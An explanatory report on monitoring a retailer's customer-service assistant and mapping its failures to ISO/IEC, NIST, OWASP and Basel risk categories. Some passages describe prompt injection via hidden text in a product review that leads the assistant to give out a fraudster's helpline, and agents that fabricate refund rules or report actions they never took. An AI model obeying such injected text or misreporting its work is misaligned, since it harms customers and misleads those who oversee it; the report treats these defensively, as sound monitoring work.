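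*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction for this bias. People label a set of conversations, and the organisation uses the labels to measure how often the grader is wrong in each direction. For the retailer, the calculation is:

true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

With the figures above, this gives (1.13% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or about 0.15%. But if the false alarm rate were 1.1%, the same number of flags would imply about 75 errors instead of 300. The retailer would need a very large labelled set to tell 1% from 1.1%, so this grader is much better at choosing conversations for people to read than at counting errors.

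Comparing models is harder still. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a calibration may not hold equally well for different models. The retailer would therefore need new human labels after a model update, when it also wants a quick answer.

Broad questions seem to make graders less reliable. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a general-purpose model read summaries of a computing service's measurements and judged each day whether the service had changed. It reported a change before any had occurred in 57% of 46 deployments in one group, and in 71% to 100% of deployments in three others. The study didn't test customer chats, but its results are a reason to have the grader check each stated refund period against the policy instead of asking it whether the assistant seems worse this week.

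All the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed about their graders combined them with human review. In the cases they describe, experts reviewed the outputs on which the grader had low confidence, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample is needed to find errors that the grader approves with high confidence. Grading also reduces privacy, because another system, possibly another company's, processes every conversation.

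### Complaints from users

Customers report some failures without being asked. They notice timeouts and garbled answers at once, but they discover a false promise about a return only when the warehouse refuses the parcel, so that complaint may arrive weeks after the chat.

Other failures produce few complaints. A customer who is wrongly told that a kettle is not refundable may believe it. A customer is probably pleased when the assistant agrees with their mistaken claim. If the assistant reveals a customer's address to someone else, the customer may never find out, because they were not in the chat. Control A.8.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 helps in such cases by having organisations give outside parties, as well as users, a way to report adverse impacts.

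User ratings alone reveal little about what went wrong. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, 17 of whom collected user feedback. Several doubted the value of simple ratings, and one who worked on legal research pointed out that a thumbs-down does not identify the failure. Some teams added a menu of likely reasons for a poor rating. The retailer's menu might include "contradicts your website" and "I couldn't reach a person".

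Practitioners in the same study often could not tell whether the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model had caused a failure. The retailer can make the cause easier to find by storing the model version, the instructions and the help-page extracts with each conversation. Staff who receive a complaint about a 60-day promise can then check whether the assistant had the right page.

Reading complaints raises fewer privacy concerns than reading randomly selected chats, since the customer has chosen to share the chat. Staff still have to spend time on complaints, and they cannot calculate an error rate from them. Workshop attendees told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

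### Repeated fixed tests

Fifty refund questions asked every morning can reveal changes after a model update, some serving faults, and invented facts about the subjects the questions cover. They miss other failures, including those that develop only in long conversations. A model can also answer the same question differently each time, so the retailer should repeat a question several times before concluding that something has changed.

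A model service can change while its version name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that suppliers may alter the software, the hardware or the model itself, and that outsiders rarely check because most detection methods are expensive. The paper offers a cheap method in which a customer repeatedly sends a very short prompt, records the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and checks whether they have shifted. This method detected changes as small as a single step of further training, but it works only where the supplier reveals these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also assumes an ordinary customer with no access to the model's internals, and aims to detect changes with few queries.

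These methods can show that the model has changed, but not that its refund answers are worse, so an alarm is a reason to run the fifty questions immediately.

Fixed tests need no customer data and little labour, though someone has to update the expected answers whenever the policy changes. The tests can also include deliberate attacks. ISO/IEC notes that some assessments can require introducing erroneous or spurious data in a controlled way. The retailer could hide a harmless instruction in a test document, such as to end every reply with "marmalade", and see whether the assistant follows it.

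### Tool logs

The assistant's tool logs record which orders it looked up, which returns it opened and what happened each time. They are the best source for finding harmful tool actions, and they can also reveal when the assistant discloses one customer's order data to another. A simple rule can check every conversation for this by comparing the logged-in customer with the owner of each order record retrieved, which requires no judgement about language.

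Another rule can check whether the assistant did what it told the customer it had done. It would flag a failure if the assistant said it had opened a return but the log contained no such request. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) found that a completion check caught all seven cases in which an agent had silently stopped early, while monitors of the agent's behaviour caught only one of three fabrications that arose naturally. The numbers are tiny, but the difference makes sense because a missing action leaves a gap in the log, and an agent may invent a refund rule without using any tool.

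The checks themselves can fail without anyone noticing. Wu found 67 checks that had been running on empty text for months. Wu's remedy was to break the system on purpose and confirm that each check raised an alarm. The retailer could do this by making the lookup return one test account's order to another.

Control A.6.2.8 of ISO/IEC 42001 calls for event logs at least while the system is in use. ISO/IEC advises keeping them for as long as the intended use requires, within the organisation's retention policies and the law. Order logs contain names, addresses and purchases, so the retailer should limit who can search them. Most of the work comes at the start, when engineers from the retailer and the software firm must agree on a shared conversation number to link their records.

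### Incident reports from elsewhere

The retailer can also learn from its supplier's notices, the news and public databases of AI incidents. These sources are most useful for failures it has not yet considered, such as a new way of hiding instructions in an image. They also help it recognise a serving fault that affects all the supplier's customers.

Small errors rarely appear in these sources. Rao and colleagues report that each database has its own criteria, and workshop attendees complained that incident monitoring depends too much on news coverage. The databases also don't record how many conversations went well, so the retailer cannot calculate a failure rate from them.

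Reading the reports takes a few hours a month and involves no customer data. Reporting the retailer's own incidents is a separate task, and sometimes a legal duty. After reading the reports, the retailer can work forward again, with better questions than it had before launch. For each relevant report, someone should ask whether the same thing could happen to the assistant and, if so, add a test.

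### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks for

ISO/IEC control A.6.2.6, on operation and monitoring, calls on the organisation to define and document what the AI system's ongoing operation needs, including at least system and performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support. Annex B suggests monitoring for general errors and checking whether the system performs as expected on real data. Possible measures include the rate at which the system resolves problems. Assessment methods should reflect actual use as closely as possible.

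Some of the guidance fits language models poorly. ISO/IEC says that the task should determine the performance criteria, but its examples (classification, regression, ranking, clustering and dimensionality reduction) do not include writing an answer to a customer. The examples of security threats are data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion. This list is not meant to be complete, but it omits prompt injection. For drift, the guidance suggests that monitoring can show when a model needs retraining, but a retailer that rents its model cannot retrain it.

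The standard also leaves most decisions to the organisation. Under clause 9.1, the organisation determines what to monitor, which methods to use, and when to measure and analyse the results, and it keeps evidence of those results. The standard sets no sample size, frequency or detection rate. According to the standard, the guidance in Annex B is not always suitable or sufficient, and organisations do not have to justify leaving parts of it out.

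This flexibility permits very limited monitoring. A retailer could track whether the assistant is online, read ten chats a month and document both. An auditor could still reasonably object that clause 9.1 calls for methods that ensure valid results, and ten chats cannot show whether the assistant's error rate stays below 0.15%. The objection would be harder to make if the retailer had specified only a "low tolerance for misinformation", so setting a numerical limit also makes the monitoring requirement stricter.

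### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Even a model's developer can take weeks to find a failure. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had three overlapping infrastructure faults in August and September 2025, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which it published that September.

The first fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during the incident. Some of them were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

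Another fault, starting on 25 August, occasionally made models produce out-of-place text, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The remaining fault was in the code that chooses the next word. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. They removed it in August, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper fault that sometimes excluded the most probable word. This fault appeared only under certain conditions, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

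Anthropic gives several reasons why it did not find the faults sooner:

- Its evaluations did not capture the decline that users noticed, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.
- The evaluations were noisy, and the company relied on them too heavily.
- Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults.
- Symptoms differed between platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other.
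- When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

The company corrected the routing, reversed the other two changes and switched to an exact method of choosing likely words. It also added tests for unexpected characters and developed more sensitive evaluations. It said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers and build better tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy. Anthropic's public status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), marks it as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

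If the retailer's assistant had used such a model, a misrouting rate of 0.8% would have affected about 1,600 conversations a month, assuming one request per conversation. The morning test would probably have missed the problem, because on average fewer than one of its fifty questions would have gone to a wrong server. If the retailer had sent all fifty in one session, nearly all would have gone to the same server, and on most mornings that server would have been a correct one. The retailer should therefore spread its tests over the day and over separate sessions, and send them by the same route as customers' messages.

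The new evaluations did not prevent a similar episode the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints to three product changes made in March and April 2026. One reduced the model's default reasoning effort. Another contained a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. The third, an instruction to keep answers short, had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop in performance for two models. Internal use and evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, and Anthropic credited users' reports with allowing it to find them.

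Both accounts show how much damage a small change outside the model can cause. They cover only faults that reached customers, so they don't show how many others the evaluations stopped. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and gradually releases changes that might reduce quality. The retailer's staff can also edit their assistant's instructions, and a request for shorter answers might lead it to omit the conditions on a refund. They should run the fifty questions before and after every edit, and keep the old wording so they can restore it if needed.

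## Mapping a model failure to organisational risk categories

When a reviewer, a log rule or a customer detects a failure, someone has to record it where the people who can act on it will see it. One false refund promise can affect four departments. Customer service gets the complaint, finance pays the refund, the legal team receives the claim, and IT hears that the assistant is broken. The risk register may then list four small problems without linking them to a common cause, because each department recorded only its own part, or omit the failure entirely, because each assumed that another had recorded it.

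A failure mode describes what the model did, while a risk category usually describes what the organisation stands to lose or which department deals with it. The retailer's register has six categories (legal, financial, privacy, security, supplier and service disruption) but none for invented facts, so someone has to work out where to record such a failure.

### From the observed behaviour to an owner

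The retailer can map a failure in six steps:

1. Describe the behaviour as someone observed it.
2. Trace the risk source.
3. Name the event.
4. List the consequences for people, the organisation and society.
5. Assign risk categories and one owner.
6. Link the controls that should have prevented or limited the failure.

Most of the six steps come from the standards. In a comparison of ISO/IEC 23894 with its own framework, NIST lists the standard's stages of risk identification as assets, risk sources, events and outcomes, controls, and consequences. The steps add the observed behaviour at the start and an owner near the end.

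"The assistant hallucinated" is a poor description of a failure because it assumes the cause. A better description is: "The assistant told a customer that opened appliances have a 60-day return period. The policy gives 30 days, for unopened goods only." If the 60 days came from an outdated help page, the model repeated its source accurately and did not hallucinate.

Staff can trace the source of a failure by finding what would have to change for it to stop. They can replay the conversation from its stored instructions and help-page extracts. Suppose they ask the same question 20 times and get a false return period 14 times. They then add the returns policy to the help pages and ask 20 more times, and the assistant is wrong once. The missing policy was the main risk source, but the model still sometimes makes up a rule, so the entry should list both as sources.

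To name the event, the retailer has to decide what counts as a single event. If an outdated page misleads 80 customers in an afternoon, the retailer can record one event that affected 80 conversations. All 80 conversations still count towards the monthly limit of 300.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess the potential consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies if a risk materialises. These include losses that other customers might suffer, even if the customer who received the wrong answer noticed the mistake and never posted the coffee machine. "None identified" is an acceptable entry for society when one person received one wrong answer. Risk estimation covers how serious the consequences are.

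One failure can belong to several categories, but it should have only one main category and one owner. For example, if a hidden instruction makes a retailer's agent email one customer's order details to a stranger, the retailer keeps one incident record, links it to the risk register entries for prompt injection, harmful tool actions and data disclosure, and counts the losses once.

The risk owner should be the person with the authority to change the main risk source. For the refund promise, this is the head of customer service, who controls the help pages. Although the main category is legal, a lawyer could only settle the claim, not prevent further ones. When the source lies with the model supplier, the owner should still be someone at the retailer, because ISO/IEC expects an organisation to remain accountable when third parties are involved.

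The last step links the failure to the controls that failed and any that were missing. ISO/IEC requires organisations to compare their controls with those in Annex A of the standard and identify any others they need. Annex A has no control specifically for hidden instructions, for instance, so the retailer has to find one elsewhere.

The retailer can record the assistant's failures under its existing categories instead of creating a seventh called "AI". ISO/IEC advises against managing objectives such as security and privacy separately for AI and for the rest of a system. A leaked address is a privacy problem whether a model or an employee leaked it, and the privacy team already knows how to handle it. The retailer can add a field to each entry to record the assistant's involvement and the failure mode. It can then list all the assistant's failures while leaving each one with the team that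 handles that type of problem.

ISO/IEC also requires a risk assessment process that can produce consistent and comparable results when repeated. The retailer can run a simple check of this by having two employees map the same ten failures separately. It needs a clearer rule wherever their mappings disagree.

### Two lists of risk sources

ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 share a list of seven risk sources, as a comparison with ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute, confirms. ISO/IEC explains each briefly in an annex to 42001:

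| Risk source | Meaning | Possible form in the retailer's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of environment | A range of situations so broad that performance is uncertain | Customers ask about anything, in any wording |
| Lack of transparency and explainability | Inability to give people appropriate information | The retailer cannot find out why an answer changed |
| Level of automation | Effects of automation on safety, fairness or security | Nobody checks an answer before the customer sees it |
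| Machine learning | Poor data or poor data collection, including poisoned data | The model learned other shops' returns policies |
| System hardware issues | Defective components, or moving a trained model between systems | Requests reach a wrongly configured server |
| System life cycle issues | Flaws in design, deployment, maintenance or retirement | The returns policy is missing from the help pages |
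| Technology readiness | Unknown limits of new technology, or complacency about mature technology | Staff stop reading chats after six good months |

The list is useful for prompting questions, especially about complacency, which is easy to forget. It works less well as a set of headings, because "System life cycle issues" is broad enough to include nearly every failure the retailer could have. There is also no heading for input the model receives during use. A malicious product review doesn't fit under the machine learning entry, which concerns the data used to build a model. ISO/IEC does not present the list as exhaustive.

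A 2024 outline draft of TS 25568, the planned guidance on generative AI, fills that gap. In it, ISO/IEC arranges risk sources by stage of the life cycle, from inception to retirement, and divides those that arise during operation more finely:

- User input data is what people type into the system. The draft's typical example is prompt injection, here meaning an attack by the user.
- Runtime input data is what the system takes in from elsewhere, such as a knowledge base or a plug-in. The typical example is indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction hides in that material.
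- Generated contents are the model's own output, which can be untruthful or infringe copyright.

Malicious use and a lack of transparency also appear under operation. The draft labels only two risk sources as new with generative AI. These are generated contents and reinforcement learning with human feedback, which trains a model by rewarding answers people prefer. It treats the others as existing problems, some of which generative AI changes or makes worse.

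The distinction between the two kinds of input is practical because the retailer can choose which documents the assistant reads but not what customers type. "Generated contents" is less helpful as a risk source. A false refund rule is itself generated content, so an analyst who records that as the source has only renamed the failure, without asking why the model produced it.

ISO/IEC also lists stakeholders for each stage. For input data these are the AI provider, the data provider and the AI customer, and for generated contents they are the provider and regulators. The heading describes them as responsible for addressing the risks, but the table's caption describes them as facing the risks. These are different groups, since a shopper faces the risk of a false promise but can do almost nothing about it. The introduction is clearer and says that making stakeholders responsible at a stage where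 they lack control can be highly inefficient. This supports choosing an owner who can change the source.

The outline has no entry for a supplier that changes a model already in service. Its clauses on risk analysis, treatment and controls contain only headings. The committee draft that followed in 2026 may differ considerably, so the retailer should use the outline for ideas but not base its risk register on it.

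### Naming the failure

Two American lists offer names for what went wrong. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, the NIST document better known as the Generative AI Profile, set out twelve risks:

- information or capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
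- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenization
- human-AI configuration, which includes people relying on a system too much
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration

*Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes these entries as risks that are unique to generative AI or made worse by it, so a plain server outage is not among them. The entries also differ in kind. Confabulation is something a model does, intellectual property is something people own, and the value chain is a place where problems can start. An organisation can therefore match a single failure to several entries without counting any cause twice.

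The other list comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation known for its rankings of software security risks. OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its Top 10 for applications built on language models in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the entries:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency, meaning that a system can do more than it should
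4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption of computing resources
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect the databases from which a model retrieves text
10. Improper output handling

This list is more convenient for a security team because it separates prompt injection from other attacks, whereas the NIST profile (Autio et al.) covers it under information security. It also has a category that clearly fits an agent refunding the wrong order. But like the NIST profile, it has no entry for sycophancy and doesn't cover serving faults well.

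The order of the OWASP list is a poor guide to how often each risk occurs. For this edition, OWASP compared expert opinion with thousands of real incidents for the first time. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, a supporter of the project, said that the two agreed most clearly on excessive agency. Prompt injection kept first place for the third time despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The retailer should therefore not copy the ranking into its register as an estimate of likelihood, although experts may be right to fear an attack that victims seldom report or even notice.

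Category names also change between editions. The 2025 OWASP list included system prompt leakage, while the 2026 list instead has hidden context exposure, which appears to be its successor. BABL AI's *NIST Releases Groundbreaking Framework for Managing Risks in Generative AI* lists "dangerous or violent recommendations" among the headings in the April 2024 draft of the NIST profile, and this became dangerous, violent or hateful content in the final text. An entry that reads "OWASP number 7" becomes ambiguous within a year, so the retailer should record the edition and the full name.

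### From hazard to harm

In prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC uses a chain of concepts from product safety: hazard, risk scenario, hazardous situation and harm. In safety engineering, a hazard is generally a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one in which people are exposed to it. The risk scenario is the course of events that leads to that situation.

The recalled heater shows how the chain works. The hazard is that the assistant can give false safety information. In the risk scenario, a recall notice is missing from the help pages, a customer asks about the heater, and the assistant replies that it is safe. The hazardous situation is a customer sitting next to a switched-on heater that they should have unplugged, and the harm is a burn.

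Recording exposure as a step between event and consequence is more precise than going straight from one to the other, because exposure and injury call for different action. If the assistant has reassured 40 owners of the heater and none has been hurt, the retailer still needs to telephone all 40 today, but a register that recorded only actual consequences would show nothing urgent.

The chain doesn't help much with the refund promise, because losing the price of a coffee machine is not normally a harm under the draft. It works well for a leaked address, where the hazardous situation begins when a violent former partner obtains the address.

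CEN-CENELEC also asks providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, whether intentional or not, including misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. For the retailer, this could mean a customer's shopping agent that disputes a refund with the assistant for hours. A list based only on human customers could easily omit this scenario.

### What the crosswalks match

A crosswalk is a table that matches the parts of one framework with those of another. NIST has published crosswalks from its AI Risk Management Framework to ISO/IEC 23894 and to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. These tables match requirements with requirements, so a reader can't use them to look up how to classify a failure.

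Suppose the retailer starts from the false refund promise. The closest item in NIST's framework is probably Measure 2.5, which concerns showing that a system is valid and reliable. The crosswalk matches this with ISO/IEC guidance on verification, deployment, technical documentation and information for users. The retailer learns from this that work on one requirement may count towards four others, but not whether the promise is a legal or a financial risk, or who should own it.

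Some matches are also very broad. Govern 4.3, on testing, identifying incidents and sharing information, corresponds to nine separate ISO/IEC entries. The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894 is coarser still, because it matches whole functions such as Map and Measure with groups of clauses. The labels need checking too, because item B.3.2 in the 42001 crosswalk appears as "AI roles and responsibilities" under Govern 2.1 but as "Management review inputs" under Govern 3.2.

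The tables are meant to help an organisation that already follows the NIST framework get certified under ISO/IEC 42001, and they save it time by showing which of its documents it can reuse.

OWASP's newer *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) starts closer to the failure, linking 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and ISO. The retailer could look up prompt injection and find relevant controls, which helps with the last of the six steps. Categories and owners depend on how a company divides its work, so no published table could supply them.

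### Thirty controls for the OWASP ten

In a master's thesis at the University of Washington, *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Bhaladhare (2026) turned the 2025 OWASP list into questions for auditors. For each of the ten risks, Bhaladhare looked for the most relevant parts of the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001. The resulting library has 30 controls in six groups of five: governance, data, risk and suppliers, technical security, documentation, and monitoring.

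Each control comes with a question, a list of suitable evidence and the OWASP risks it addresses. The question about roles, for example, is who owns the model and whether the auditor can see the document that records this. Eight of the 30 controls address misinformation. They range from measuring how often the model gives made-up answers to telling users that they are dealing with an AI system.

According to Bhaladhare, the source standards had no dedicated entry for three OWASP risks: system prompt leakage, vector and embedding weaknesses, and unbounded consumption. The thesis covers each with a composite control that joins two NIST items. The control for unbounded consumption joins an item on planning responses to risks with one on matching the effort to the organisation's risk tolerance, and it calls for usage limits, cost alerts and timeouts. The gap is real, but which risks fall within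 it is less clear than the thesis suggests, because five other controls in the library, including one for misinformation, also join two NIST items and Bhaladhare doesn't count them as composite.

To test the library, Bhaladhare invented three organisations with weak, moderate and strong governance and wrote policies, risk registers and test reports for them. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then scored each control from 0 (nothing exists) to 5 (automated and continually improving). The tool's overall scores were 23%, 33% and 71%, in the intended order. A graduate student with some audit experience and a compliance professional independently scored the same 90 cases. They agreed on 72.2% of them, and the model came within half a point of their average on 81.1%.

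The second figure overstates how closely the model agreed with the two people. If one gave a 3 and the other a 4, their average was 3.5, and the model counted as agreeing whether it chose 3 or 4. Both people also knew Bhaladhare and had seen the expected score ranges. The thesis gives overall percentages of 33% and 71%, but its mean scores of 2.20 and 4.03 out of 5 work out to 44% and about 81%.

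The weakest organisation claimed to protect privacy and to test against attacks but supplied no documents. The model gave these claims a 1, and both people gave them a 3. The written scale allows only a 1 for an undocumented claim, so the model followed it more closely. Whether that makes for a better audit depends on how much an auditor should trust a plausible explanation.

After some corrections, the retailer could use the library as a checklist for linking controls. The thesis lists data acquisition, quality and provenance as controls A.7.2 to A.7.4 of ISO/IEC 42001, but in the standard they are A.7.3 to A.7.5. The OWASP references also need updating to the 2026 list. All the evidence came from invented organisations, so the results cannot show how well the controls would reveal problems in a real one.

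### Three failures worked through

The table applies the six steps and the published lists to three failures of the retailer's assistant.

| | Wrong refund statement | Injected instruction | Silent model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed behaviour | The assistant offers 60 days for opened goods | The assistant gives out a helpline number that isn't the retailer's | Nine of the fifty morning answers are wrong, up from one |
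| Risk source | Policy missing from the help pages, no check on answers | Hidden text in a product review | Supplier can change the model without notice |
| Match in the seven risk sources of ISO/IEC 42001 | Life cycle issues, level of automation | No close match | Life cycle issues, lack of transparency |
| Match in the ISO/IEC outline of TS 25568 | Generated contents | Runtime input data | None |
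| Event | A false statement to a customer | The assistant obeys the hidden text | The supplier replaces the model |
| Consequences for people | Wasted postage, a dispute | Callers give card details to a fraudster | More customers get wrong answers |
| Consequences for the retailer | A refund, staff time, a possible claim | Compensation, an investigation | Earlier test results no longer apply |
| Consequences for society | None identified from one case | More money for fraudsters | The supplier's other clients may have the same problem |
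| Risk named by Autio and colleagues | Confabulation | Information security | Value chain and component integration |
| Entry in the 2026 OWASP list | Misinformation | Prompt injection | Supply chain risks, in part |
| Main category, then others | Legal, financial | Security, privacy, financial | Supplier, service disruption |
| Owner | Head of customer service | Head of security | Manager of the supplier contract |
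| Controls to link | Check of return periods, sampling of refund chats | Limits on what the assistant reads, list of approved phone numbers | Notice clause, morning test, return to the old version |

The false helpline number shows why employees should describe a failure before diagnosing it. The number came from the review, but it can be traced there only through the stored extracts. To the employee who spots it, it looks like an invented fact. If the employee files it under confabulation, customer service will add the correct number to the help pages and close the case, while the review stays online and keeps causing the model to give out the false number.

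Classifying the silent update needs similar caution. The retailer has observed eight more wrong answers than the day before. The supplier may have changed the model, but the software firm may equally have edited the instructions, or someone at the retailer may have deleted a help page. Until they know the cause, staff should record the risk source as "unknown" and name whoever runs the investigation as the owner. Wrongly blaming the supplier would start an argument and leave the fault in place.

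Once the retailer has confirmed the update, customer service still has to correct each refund error that followed, and each one still counts towards the monthly limit. The incident records should link to the update so that the head of customer service doesn't rewrite help pages that were already correct.

### The event types banks use

A retailer can invent its own categories, but banks have less freedom. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank regulators, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. Under its framework, banks sort such losses into seven event types. A bank's assistant could contribute to nearly all of them:

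| Basel event type | Possible failure involving an assistant |
|---|---|
| Internal fraud | An employee edits the instructions so that the assistant waives a friend's fees |
| External fraud | A criminal hides an instruction in a document the assistant reads |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | An assistant for managers recommends discriminatory treatment of staff |
| Clients, products and business practices | The assistant misleads a customer about the terms of a loan |
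| Damage to physical assets | Unlikely, unless the assistant controls equipment |
| Business disruption and system failures | The supplier's servers fail and customers cannot get answers |
| Execution, delivery and process management | An agent sends a payment to the wrong account |

Invented facts can fall under different categories in this scheme. Suppose an assistant invents a rule that customers may repay a mortgage early without a fee. If a customer relies on the rule and the bank has to honour it, the loss belongs under "clients, products and business practices". The Committee's detailed examples for that category include "model errors", though the phrase predates language models.

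If instead an employee asks the same question and processes a repayment without the fee, the loss looks more like execution, delivery and process management, whose examples include miscommunication and "model / system misoperation". If a fraudster had planted the rule in a document, the loss would be external fraud. If the false answer came from a software fault at the supplier, one could also argue for business disruption and system failures.

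The assistant's sentence is identical in all four cases, but the Basel event type differs. Event types describe how a loss arises, which depends here on who introduced the false statement and who acted on it. A bank therefore needs a written rule for choosing the event type and a separate field in its loss records for the failure mode. Without that field, losses from invented facts would be spread across four event types, and each group might look too small to deserve attention.

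The scheme has other limits as a record of model failures. Its definition of operational risk includes legal risk but excludes reputational risk. The framework's standard threshold for loss data is €20,000, so a bank could leave out thousands of small, unrelated errors and its data would still count as complete. An assistant that cheats each customer out of €5 would not appear in the data, though a regulator might still notice it. A failure that caused no loss would also be missing, even if it nearly caused one.

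### The Air Canada ruling

A Canadian case decided in 2024 closely resembles the retailer's refund promise. In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after his trip, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

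Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that it had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate and that Moffatt had lost money by relying on the answer. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this idea, holding that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

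The six steps give much the same result as for the retailer. The event was a false statement about a refund, the traveller lost money and time, and the main category is legal. A bank would have put such a loss under "clients, products and business practices", though it might not have recorded so small a sum. Worldwide newspaper coverage probably did the airline more damage than the award, but the Basel scheme has no category for such damage.

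The risk source was different, though. The retailer's assistant had no returns policy to consult, whereas Air Canada's chatbot linked to the page with the correct rule. The airline argued that Moffatt could have checked that page, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. A retailer may therefore still be liable when its assistant contradicts the returns policy, even if the policy is on the help pages or linked under every answer.

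The decision does not bind other courts, and a retailer elsewhere would need advice on its own consumer law. The tribunal also did not establish what kind of software the chatbot was. Given the date, it may well have used prepared answers instead of a language model. The legal category is the same either way, because the customer received the same false promise. The difference matters a great deal to the owner, however, because an airline only has to correct a prepared answer once, while a language model may produce the same false rule again in different words.

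## Estimating the risk and comparing it with the limits

Once a failure has an owner, the retailer needs to know how large the risk is and whether it is acceptable. Clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess the consequences of each risk and, "where applicable", its realistic likelihood. The organisation must then determine the level of each risk, compare that level with its risk criteria and decide which risks to treat first. Repeated assessments must be able to give consistent, valid and comparable results.

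Two employees will get consistent and comparable results if they use the same definition of a wrong refund statement and count over the same period. Valid results are harder to get, because the number also has to reflect what happens to customers. A monthly count of complaints might be consistent, but it would leave out customers who didn't complain because they believed a false refusal. The ISO/IEC standard doesn't specify how to calculate a level of risk or what makes a likelihood realistic, and an organisation could use the words "where applicable" to justify skipping the estimate.

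### Wrong refund statements

The retailer's staff read 500 randomly chosen conversations a month. After three months, they have read 1,500 and found six with a wrong statement about refunds, which is 0.4%. At that rate, about 800 of the retailer's 200,000 conversations a month contain such a statement, which is above the limit of 300 the retailer set before launch.

The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only six errors, and another 1,500 conversations might have contained three or ten. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.15% to 0.87%, or from about 290 to 1,740 errors a month. At the lower rate, only 2.5% of samples this size would contain six or more errors, and at the upper rate, only 2.5% would contain six or fewer.

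The limit of 300 errors a month is just inside the interval, so the sample does not quite rule out that the assistant meets it. If the true figure were exactly 300, about one sample in 37 would contain six or more errors. The retailer should decide in advance whether to accept or reject an assistant when the interval contains the limit. If it rejects only when the whole interval is above 300, this assistant passes even though the best estimate is 800. If it accepts only when the whole interval is below 300, it will also reject some assistants that meet the limit. To show that an assistant that really made 150 errors a month met the limit, staff would have to read roughly 10,700 random conversations.

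The stricter rule is fairer when customers bear the loss, as they do with false refusals. Here the best estimate is more than twice the limit, so the retailer has little reason to wait for more evidence before acting.

Staff could still get a much better estimate from the same 75 hours of reading. If one conversation in ten concerns refunds, only about 150 of the 1,500 they read could have contained the error. If they had read 1,500 refund conversations instead, they would have expected to find about 60 errors, and the interval would have been roughly 610 to 1,030 errors a month.

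The retailer also has to estimate the consequences. Suppose 5% of the customers who receive a wrong statement lose €120 each, for instance by giving up a valid claim. The expected harm is then 800 × 5% × €120, or €4,800 a month, with a range of about €1,700 to €10,400 from the ends of the interval. Even at the limit of 300 errors, customers would lose €1,800 a month.

The 5% estimate also needs evidence. If staff followed up 100 affected customers and found five who had lost money, the true share could be anywhere from 1.6% to 11%. The retailer's own burden is easier to calculate. Its support team can correct about 300 cases a month, so even if staff found all 800 errors, about 500 would remain uncorrected.

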